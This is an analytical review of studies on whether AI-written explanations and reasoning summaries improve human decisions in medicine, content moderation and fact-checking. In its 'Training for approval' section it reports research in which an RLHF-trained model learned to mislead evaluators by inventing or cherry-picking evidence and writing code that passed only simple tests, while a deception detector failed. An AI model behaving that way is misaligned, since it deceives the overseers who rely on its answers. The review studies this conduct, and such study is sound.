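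The recorded time fell by 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 before the pilot to 7.8 during it, so a doctor who saved 15 minutes would have saved more than the recorded time for the whole task. But the records may be incomplete. April Liang, a hospital doctor and one of the researchers, estimates that a discharge summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. A log of time spent in the document could leave out time spent looking through the patient's notes, which a draft might shorten, and time spent reading the drafts in email. The researchers think the doctors overestimated the savings because revising a draft feels easier than writing from scratch.

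The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although TechTarget notes that two of the ten who answered the survey got worse. AI-written summaries may also need less revision than those written by physicians. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians who edited accounts of 100 hospital stays to a common standard changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. These percentages don't show how long the physicians took to find what needed changing.

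Doctors gave feedback on 100 of the Stanford drafts and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They commented on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the true error rates could be higher. Some drafts failed to convey doubt about a diagnosis, much as the Mill Lane summary left out the word "borderline". Still, the doctors rated 88 of the 100 as harmless even without editing. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided it posed no risk.

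A doctor who has treated a patient all week can notice an omission in a draft from memory, so checking it takes almost no time. Liang found the drafts most helpful for long-stay patients she had first met shortly before they left. For those patients, she would have to search the notes to find what a draft had missed, and a three-minute search would cancel out the largest time saving the pilot recorded.

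Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026, before a similar tool arrived from its records supplier. If a hospital buys such a tool and its doctors estimate that it saves them ten minutes per discharge, the hospital might plan for 17 extra hours per 100 discharges. Based on Stanford's records, it would gain fewer than five hours, and its doctors would have to make up the other 12.

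## Do summaries make decisions more accurate?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people are more accurate when a language model explains its answers than when it gives only the answers. In one, people who forecast incomes and school results did no better with explanations. In the other, people who answered law-school logic questions got 72.5% right with explanations and 48.5% without. Neither experiment used true reasoning summaries, because the models wrote their explanations on request and not as shortened traces. But the participants, like the Mill Lane moderator, had to judge an answer with the help of a few sentences of reasons.

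### Forecasts about people

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 online participants a table of facts about a person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Each participant decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they were right. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for the incomes.

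A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which was either neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extreme version, the researchers told GPT-4o to use propaganda and logical fallacies. One case was a 17-year-old student who had never failed a class and had been absent twice. The neutral explanation listed these facts as good signs, while in the extreme one GPT-4o called any doubt "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential". GPT-4o gave its prediction before its reasons, so all the explanations were post-hoc rationales.

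Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). Reliance did differ (*p* = 0.03), but the neutral explanations raised it most. People who read them followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its predictions, by about 0.45 standard deviations, or probably about one extra case in 20. The mildly persuasive explanations raised reliance by about 0.37 standard deviations, which was just short of significant. The effect was smaller for the propaganda, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

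Explanations can increase reliance on an AI without measurably improving accuracy. If GPT-4o is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise acceptance of both its right and wrong answers by five percentage points, accuracy rises by only two points. With 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more, so it rules out a large benefit from these explanations but not a small one.

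The researchers' other findings come from exploratory analyses, which they hadn't planned as tests of their hypotheses. Participants in every group followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations seemed to narrow the gap, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. About 30% of participants given predictions alone and 31% of those given neutral explanations were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but that difference could be due to chance.

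Response times were longest with the extreme explanations and varied widely in both persuasive groups. The explanations appeared word by word, and timing began only once they were complete, so the response times exclude the time they took to appear. At the average speed of 16 words a second, a 150-word explanation would add about nine seconds.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested 80 science and engineering students on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Each student answered ten four-option questions and earned money for every right answer. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question. The researchers chose questions on which six of its suggestions were right and four were wrong, so the model alone scored 60%.

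| What students saw | Accuracy | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students with ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than ChatGPT-5 alone. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw just its answers. About 16 points came from accepting more of its right answers, and eight came from correcting more of its errors. Agreeing with the model more often can't explain those eight points, so the explanations did improve the students' judgement. The probabilities didn't help, possibly because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

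Even the best group failed to find the right answer on 52.5% of the questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong. Some people in the group may have rejected its wrong answer and picked another wrong one, so the group accepted ChatGPT-5's wrong answers at most 52.5% of the time.

The improvement in accuracy is too large to dismiss as chance, but the improvement in catching errors is less certain. Each group had 20 students who each judged four wrong answers, for a total of 80 judgements. Even if these were independent, the true rise in the share of errors corrected could be from 5 to 35 percentage points. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so at least one is probably a mistake. All the students answered questions from the same set of ten, so the effect might be smaller with other questions.

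In a second task, Cohen and colleagues used visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The groups with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. Students with written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose its answer 84.2% of the time when it was right, but they corrected only 16.2% of its errors. That correction rate was the lowest of any group with AI help, although the differences weren't significant. The comparison is also rough because the groups got predictions from different models and didn't all solve the same puzzles.

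A smaller experiment separated the effects of the answer and the explanation. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw a written explanation or heat map. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 when working alone, 3.61 after seeing the answer, and 3.81 after seeing the explanation.

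### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a popular account of such mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. If it only answers "yes", the reader must trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She then has to search for a path herself only if the AI's path is faulty. This way, she can be more accurate than either she or the AI would be alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

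Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person check the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze is just as easy to check if the AI guessed the answer and found the path afterwards. A perfectly faithful list of a model's thousands of numerical weights would be useless to someone deciding one case.

The theory seems to fit the two experiments. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student who reads that an option confuses a cause with an effect can check this against the passage. In the forecasting task, participants could check every fact in the explanation against the table, but this did not tell them whether the prediction was right. The 17-year-old may have a clean record and few absences, as the explanation claims, and still fail the class.

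However, Fok and Weld put logic questions among the tasks where explanations don't allow verification. They sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments, and found that explanations allowed verification in only five. In all five, people with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores did so too. One of the three was logical reasoning with written rationales, in the experiment from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations. So, going by Fok and Weld's classification, explanations shouldn't have helped much on the LSAT questions. Fok and Weld also classified the experiments after the results were in, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

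The theory might still be right, because Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each of the four options, not just the one it recommended. Fok and Weld had discussed a similar situation, a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest. They predicted that drawing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because the reader would still have to work out the other two, but that drawing all three would. If the students saw reasons for and against every option, they could compare the options, which a single rationale doesn't allow.

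This could also explain why the expert explanations helped less, if they covered only the recommended answer. But Cohen and colleagues didn't test this, and ChatGPT-5 may have written clearer explanations. A good test would give one group ChatGPT-5's sentences about all four options and another group only its sentences about the recommended one.

Explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. The rule behind a puzzle is visible in the grid, so a student who reads that the number of shapes rises by one in each panel should be able to check this quickly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into a picture takes mental effort. Claude also had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so its explanations may have been poor.

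Fok and Weld could accept either reason, since they treat verifiability as a matter of degree that depends on the wording, the layout and the reader's knowledge. That is sensible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because a defender can claim that any explanation that failed was too difficult to check. To avoid this, researchers should first measure how quickly and reliably people can check an answer that comes with an explanation, and then test whether those measurements predict which explanations help a different group of people.

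Another theory is that explanations help when they give people relevant information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments on this basis. In one, people tried to detect deceptive text, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they offered little that people couldn't work out themselves. Fok and Weld list deceptive reviews among the tasks where explanations don't allow verification. The two theories don't strictly conflict here, because Fok and Weld count an explanation as successful only if people who use it outperform both the AI alone and people alone. But the deception experiment suggests that an explanation can be of some use without making an answer verifiable.

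The information theory also explains the forecasting results, since GPT-4o's explanations repeated facts from the table. It also explains cases that the verifiability theory doesn't. A moderator who doesn't know that "rat" can mean informer learns something useful if a summary tells her, even though she can't confirm it from the post. But if the summary is wrong about the slang, she has no way to catch the error. New information helps on average only if it is usually right, whereas being able to check an answer helps most when the model is wrong.

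### Explanations for content moderators

In content moderation, an explanation can add new information by spelling out what a post implies. In *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), 454 crowd workers moderated 30 posts. Some workers saw explanations written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers. These named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or said why an offensive-looking post was harmless. On ten toxic posts that were easy to misjudge, GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points and the researchers' by 7.2.

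GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and its explanations were right for only six of those ten posts. On average, they raised accuracy by 2.4 points. If the right ones helped as much as the researchers' explanations did, the wrong ones must have lowered accuracy by nearly five points. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper's figures for the two groups are slightly inconsistent. For one post that GPT-3.5 wrongly explained as harmless, 39.8% of workers who saw the explanation made the right decision, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. A newer model would make fewer such errors, but each one might be no less harmful.

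The workers who saw no explanation also saw no AI verdict. An explanation that names a stereotype implies that the post is toxic, so some of the improvement may come from this hint. Zhang and colleagues also tested workers who saw only the name of the group that GPT-3.5 thought the post targeted, which is close to a bare recommendation. These workers were no more accurate than those without help, so the full explanations probably added something beyond the verdict. Both kinds of help raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

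*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) found a larger improvement from highlighting words that showed a post's intent, such as a threat or an insult. The 100 participants, recruited through an online work platform, each judged about 63 posts. Their accuracy was 79% with the intent highlights and 67% with no highlights, while an automatic classifier scored 70%. People with the highlights therefore outperformed the classifier by nine percentage points; the 12.9% stated in the paper is the relative difference.

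As a control, Carvallo and colleagues also highlighted words at random. Accuracy was then 66%, which shows that coloured words alone don't make people more accurate. But like the explanations in *BiasX*, a tag that marks words as a threat hints at the verdict. People who saw the classifier's probability instead of highlights scored 71%, so the tags may have contributed about eight of the 12 points. The study used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed, so the result may not carry over to disputed posts like the Mill Lane one.

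With similar tags, the Snapchat moderators became slightly faster but no more accurate, whereas Carvallo's participants became more accurate but took six seconds longer. The two groups saw different posts, which may explain the difference. Another possible reason, based on the information theory, is that professionals already know what counts as a threat, so tags mainly show them where to look, while crowd workers may also learn from the tags how to classify the words. If so, a company with trained moderators should expect much less than a 12-point improvement.

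### The average over many experiments

The LSAT result looks unusual compared with the wider evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 0.09 is about one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

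Even that one point may be an overestimate. The studies with the highest risk of bias found an average benefit of 0.28 standard deviations, while the most reliable ones found 0.05. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

Haag included explanations that list influential features, show similar examples or describe what would change the AI's answer, but not written arguments, which could work better. The advantage of ChatGPT-5's explanations on the LSAT questions was about 1.5 standard deviations, more than 15 times Haag's average, but the study had only 20 people per group. Effects that large usually shrink when someone repeats the experiment with more people.

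Staff with AI help may be less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate. The second case will become more common as models improve. There may still be good reasons to have a person decide, such as accountability or a legal requirement, even if that doesn't make decisions more accurate.

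Explanations might help more if people could learn when to trust them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind that finding according to whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people using AI performed 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone. With both, they performed 0.30 above it, though the range of likely values includes zero. Only ten of the studies gave any participants feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so some other difference between the studies could explain the result.

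Marusich's participants had explanations and feedback, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate. This may be because chance plays a large part in who passes a class. If a student with a good record fails, a participant who trusted the explanation learns that she was wrong but not what she should have noticed. Berger and colleagues also make the general point that noisy or delayed feedback teaches people little.

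Feedback at work is often worse than in these experiments. An asylum caseworker may wait months for a tribunal to overturn a refusal, and she may never hear what happened to a claimant if nobody appealed the decision. A moderator might learn that she removed a harmless post if its author complains, but hear nothing about a threat she left up. An employer that plants cases with known answers to test its summaries could also give staff feedback by showing them the result of each one straight away. Berger and colleagues' findings make this worth trying, especially for decisions where the case file shows why an answer was wrong.

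## How do plausible summaries mislead reviewers?

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read reasoning summaries accepted 51% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw no explanation. The summaries offered little protection against wrong answers, but these figures don't show that they made people more likely to accept one. Experiments in which researchers planted errors, changed the tone of an explanation or trained a model to win approval give clearer evidence of how explanations mislead.

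### One set of problems, five kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues recruited about 125 high-school graduates and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, since someone who can work out the answer doesn't need the explanation. Four problems were the same for everyone and four varied between participants, and the model was wrong on two problems in each set.

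Each person saw the answers in one of five forms. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's trace or a summary of it in under 250 words. A fourth group saw a one-sided rationale. To produce it, the researchers gave another model the problem and the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the last group, that model wrote one case for the answer and one against it.

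| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

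The gap would be zero if people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The paper gives two slightly different accuracy figures for most groups (56.2% and 57.5% for summaries), and the table uses the ones that match the acceptance rates.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw summaries or traces accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, though for traces the difference in wrong answers was only 0.2 points. People with traces also told right from wrong answers about as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results contradict the study's conclusions that traces and one-sided rationales persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

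Palod and colleagues also claim that traces and rationales raised false trust above the level of the answer-only group, but that group had the highest false trust. They attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge, which may explain why people do badly with a bare answer but doesn't support the claim.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the largest improvement on the bare answer, 7.3 points, is only about one standard error. The 3.2-point improvement for summaries is less than half a standard error, and their true effect could be anything from 17 fewer wrong answers accepted per hundred to 11 more.

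The appendix reports twelve significance tests on people's judgements, each comparing another group with the group that saw both sides. Two results were below the usual 5% threshold. People with one-sided rationales accepted more wrong answers (*p* = 0.017), and people with the bare answer were less accurate (*p* = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for twelve tests. Simple comparisons of the raw percentages give *p*-values of about 0.12 and 0.15, and the paper's own ranges for these two differences include zero. The paper doesn't test summaries against the bare answer, the comparison an employer would need most.

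An example in the appendix also suggests that giving arguments for and against an answer has a limit, even if the benefit is real. The model solves a calculus problem correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but doesn't identify any in the answer, so a reader who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible.

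### Knowing a little about the problem

Before judging each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. Their accuracy varied with what they knew:

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
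| One-sided rationale | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Palod and colleagues warn that summaries are riskiest for people with partial knowledge (the middle column), who had the lowest accuracy of those given any explanation. This is plausible, because someone who recognises the terms in a summary may think she has followed an argument she can't check. But people with partial knowledge and no explanation did even worse. Some groups also look tiny. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but 79.2% would fit 19 correct judgements out of 24, and 61.5% would fit 8 out of 13.

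The paper recommends showing arguments on both sides to people who can't solve the problem themselves. For these people, though, reasoning traces did slightly better on both accuracy and false trust (43.9% false trust, against 45.9% for the two-sided arguments).

People who knew the answer and saw no explanation judged 80% of cases correctly, a higher share than people who didn't know the answer managed with any explanation. They had also given their own answer before they saw the model's. If this carries over to moderation, knowing that "rat" can mean informer would protect the Mill Lane moderator better than a well-written summary.

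### Taking fluency for competence

People who write clearly about a subject usually understand it. Readers may assume the same of a language model, which can write clearly about things it has got wrong. Palod and colleagues suspect that participants in their experiment made this assumption, because the traces and summaries sounded like an expert working through a problem.

Participants' ratings fit this suspicion. People with a one-sided rationale said in 83% of cases that it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with 64% for summaries and 56.5% for traces. Yet a different model had written the rationale without seeing any of the original reasoning. People accepted the answer 77% of the time when they found a summary helpful and 25% of the time when they didn't, but they judged correctly about equally often in both cases (57.0% and 58.3%).

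A feeling of understanding is sometimes accurate. On the law-school questions, students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and Cohen and colleagues found that those explanations also helped them most.

Researchers worried that fluent explanations could mislead moderators before reasoning summaries existed. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,400 people in the United States about 100 tweets. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to generate one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it wasn't. In one tweet, a user suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. The explanation of why this was hateful was that it played down Nazi ideology. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4 on a scale from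 1 (not hateful) to 5. Three others who read that explanation rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the majority from "not hateful" to "hateful".

For tweets that the original dataset labels as harmless, short arguments that they were hateful raised the average hatefulness rating from 3.16 to 3.64. Readers also rated these wrong arguments as more fluent than the right ones (3.91 against 3.33), more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03) and more sound (3.49 against 3.14). Arguments that hateful tweets were harmless scored only 2.35 for soundness, but they still lowered the average hatefulness rating from 3.96 to 3.57.

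Wang and colleagues' best-known figure, that explanations made people misclassify about 20% of tweets, is less reliable. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three raters who saw an explanation differed from that of three raters who saw none. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation, especially about tweets as disputable as these. The "harmless" ones scored above the middle of the scale even without an explanation. The survey also can't isolate the effect of fluency, because the more fluent arguments were usually more persuasive in other ways too.

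In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in fact-checking. They compared a model's explanations with search engine passages, and their 80 crowd workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people found explanations persuasive when the model was wrong. It attributes the term for this effect, "adversarial helpfulness", to another researcher.

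A later fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), had the more encouraging result that explanations didn't increase overreliance when people could open two passages of evidence with a click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and many used them to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Palod and colleagues deliberately studied people who couldn't check the answer, so their experiment is closer to a worst case than a moderator's situation, since moderators can at least open the thread.

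### Agreeing with the verdict

The moderator sees the word "remove" before she reads the reasons for it, so she may read the four sentences for confirmation instead of testing them. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" when a first judgement pulls later ones towards it.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice bad reasoning behind a verdict, whether or not they agree with it. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture of a social situation, a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound in some cases, but in the others the researchers had deleted an important step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed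 with the verdict, and whether they would trust the model with similar judgements.

| Planted error | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

Workers who agreed more with the verdict also tended to trust the model more (correlation 0.82). They tended to report fewer errors too, but that link was much weaker (−0.29). Park and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that agreement made workers careless. Someone who notices an error has good reason to agree less, and the workers answered the question about errors first.

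The table is more informative because the researchers chose the verdict. People reported every type of planted error more often when the verdict was wrong, but they also reported more errors in sound reasoning. With these false alarms subtracted, a missing step raised error reports by 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 points when it was wrong, while a contradiction raised them by 51 and 55 points respectively. Disliking a verdict seems to have made people more suspicious but not much better at finding the flaw. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, since reasoning that leads to a wrong moral verdict may contain a flaw that nobody planted.

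If the moderator agrees with a correct verdict but misses a flaw in the reasons, she still decides the case correctly. Anchoring harms her decision when she accepts a verdict she would have rejected had she looked at the post first. None of these experiments moved the verdict to test this directly. In Palod and colleagues' study, the answer came after the trace or summary but before the rationales. People with one-sided rationales accepted the most wrong answers and people with arguments on both sides accepted the fewest, so the answer's position can't be the whole explanation.

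### Missing steps and missing doubts

About 60% of Park's participants failed to notice a missing step, even though the researchers had asked them whether the reasoning contained an error. A moderator gets no such prompt and may notice even fewer missing steps. She can notice an omission only if she knows what should have been there, whereas contradictions and invented details appear in the text. But some participants may have noticed the gap and thought the step too obvious to state, so the figure may exaggerate their carelessness.

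Missing steps also did little to reduce people's agreement with the verdict. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.21 for sound reasoning, 4.00 with a step missing, 3.52 with a contradiction and 3.38 with an invented detail. Park and colleagues also counted how often someone missed the error and reported high agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of cases with a missing step, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invented detail. For missing steps, the appendix gives 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong, which can't average to 27.5%, but missing steps have the highest rate in both sets of figures.

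Omissions were also the most common error when six models wrote their own explanations. It is unclear how common they were, because one part of the paper reports omissions in between 56% and 68% of the explanations, while another reports errors of any type in only 23% of one model's explanations.

This matters for reasoning summaries because they leave things out by design. In the calculus example from Palod and colleagues, the trace works through each step of an integral, while the summary replaces those steps with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find" and the result. The trace also includes a doubt about whether the rule being used always holds, followed by a check. The summary gives the rule without that doubt. The answer was right in this case, but if the model had made a mistake in the omitted calculation, a reviewer could not have found it by reading the summary, however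 carefully.

Confident wording can also make readers less likely to report errors. Park and colleagues presented the same reasoning in a hedged tone ("might", "possibly"), a neutral tone, or a confident tone ("definitely", "obvious"). Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These averages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so they seem to include sound reasoning too, and fewer false alarms could explain part of the drop. Still, this is the cleanest evidence that style affects scrutiny, because the researchers changed little besides the words that express certainty.

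Tone did not clearly affect how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the model, so a survey of staff trust could miss tone's effect on scrutiny.

The Mill Lane summary made the conclusion sound more certain by dropping the word "borderline" and ending with "The post therefore breaks the rule".

### Does length look like confidence?

The experiments on explanations give little support to the idea that readers take an explanation's length as a sign that the model is sure of its answer. Readers might do this because a long explanation may look like careful work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were wordy.

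In Wang's survey, GPT-3 wrote some of its arguments step by step, which made them more than twice as long as the others. Long arguments for the wrong verdict raised the hatefulness rating of harmless tweets by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.48 for short ones. They lowered the rating of hateful tweets by 0.15 points, compared with 0.39 for short ones. A longer argument gives readers more chances to notice mistakes. Wang and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted steps to defend a wrong verdict, which made its argument less convincing.

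In the study by Palod and colleagues, people didn't accept answers with longer explanations more often either. They accepted 64.5% of all answers with full traces and 66.0% with one-sided rationales of at most 250 words. This comparison is only suggestive, because traces and rationales differ in more than length. A proper test would compare an argument with the same argument padded with words that add nothing.

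Some people also stop reading long explanations before the end. Wang and colleagues showed 300 people pairs of step-by-step arguments, first that a tweet was hateful and then that it wasn't. The pairs averaged 173 words. For some people on phones, the text ran off the screen, and 69 of the 300 didn't scroll to the end, so they may have seen only the argument that the tweet was hateful. When the researchers excluded them, fewer tweets counted as misclassified, but people who scroll to the end are probably more careful readers in general.

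### Training for approval

A model can also learn to write explanations that persuade people. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook an error, the training rewards the wrong answer as if it were right.

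Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained a small model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. One version got its reward from a model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from a model trained on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies. They then hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which option was right.

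With the first reward, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. With the second, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy barely changed. After training with the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of cases, up from 42.9% and above the 50% expected from random guessing.

According to the evaluators' comments, the trained model defended wrong answers by picking out convenient evidence from the passage, inventing evidence, or making subtle errors about cause and effect. In a separate programming experiment, the trained model wrote code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run but failed on harder cases and was less readable. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 points, although neither model had been told to deceive anyone.

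Software may not catch the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

The effect may be larger or smaller with current systems. The models were small by 2024 standards, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than anyone can read properly in three minutes. An asylum caseworker who reads the whole transcript would catch more of the invented evidence. But a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post has to trust the summary of the rest of the thread, much as those evaluators had to trust the model about the passage.

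Palod and colleagues suspect that RLHF also made their one-sided rationales so persuasive, but they didn't test this. A company could create the same problem without training a model from scratch. If it tuned its summariser to produce text that moderators rate as helpful, or that leads them to accept the recommendation, it would reward convincing mistakes along with good explanations. It could avoid this by rewarding correct decisions on cases with known answers.

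## Do summaries help staff escalate the right cases?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model's written reasons help staff pass the right cases to a second reviewer. Recent studies of security alerts, money laundering and medical triage come close, but they tested models without staff, didn't measure escalation, or introduced the reasons together with a better detection system. The cost of escalation is easier to work out, and the arithmetic shows how a reassuring summary could do harm even when most decisions are right.

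### When is a second review worth its cost?

The Mill Lane moderator can accept the recommendation, reject it, or pass the post to a senior colleague. Escalating uses the colleague's time, so it pays only if the moderator's own verdict is likely enough to be wrong:

Escalate if chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a second review

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this cut-off minimises expected cost when an AI model decides whether to hand a case to a person, provided the model estimates its own accuracy correctly. The same arithmetic applies to a moderator. If an error costs 40 units and a review costs 2, she should escalate whenever the chance of error is above 2/40, or 5%.

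Suppose she thinks she has an 8% chance of being wrong. Her expected loss from deciding alone is 3.2 units, compared with 2 units for escalating, so she should escalate. Then she reads a summary that leaves out the word "borderline", and her estimate falls to 3%. The expected loss from deciding alone now seems to be only 1.2 units, so she keeps the case. But the true risk is still 8%. Over 100 such cases, she would make eight errors and lose 320 units, compared with 200 if she had escalated them all.

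A summary can also rightly lower her estimate by pointing to a fact that settles the case. Suppose summaries let her sort those 100 cases into 70 with a 2% risk and 30 with a 22% risk. The average is still 8%, but she can now escalate only the 30 riskier cases, and the total cost falls to 116 units (60 for reviews and 56 for errors in the other 70). Summaries improve escalation if they help staff tell risky cases from safe ones, but worsen it if they only make staff more confident about every case.

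The 5% cut-off applies only if the senior colleague is always right. If the colleague would get 2% of these cases wrong, the cut-off rises to 7%. The harm done by an error also depends on the verdict. If wrongly removing a harmless post does 5 units of harm instead of 40, the moderator should escalate a removal only when the chance of error is above 40%.

### Missed and needless escalations

A missed escalation is a case that a reviewer decides wrongly on her own when a second reviewer would have corrected the mistake. A needless escalation is a case that she escalates but would have decided correctly alone. Needless escalations aren't always mistakes. With the costs above, a case is worth escalating if she has a 6% risk of deciding it wrongly, even though she would decide 94% of such cases correctly.

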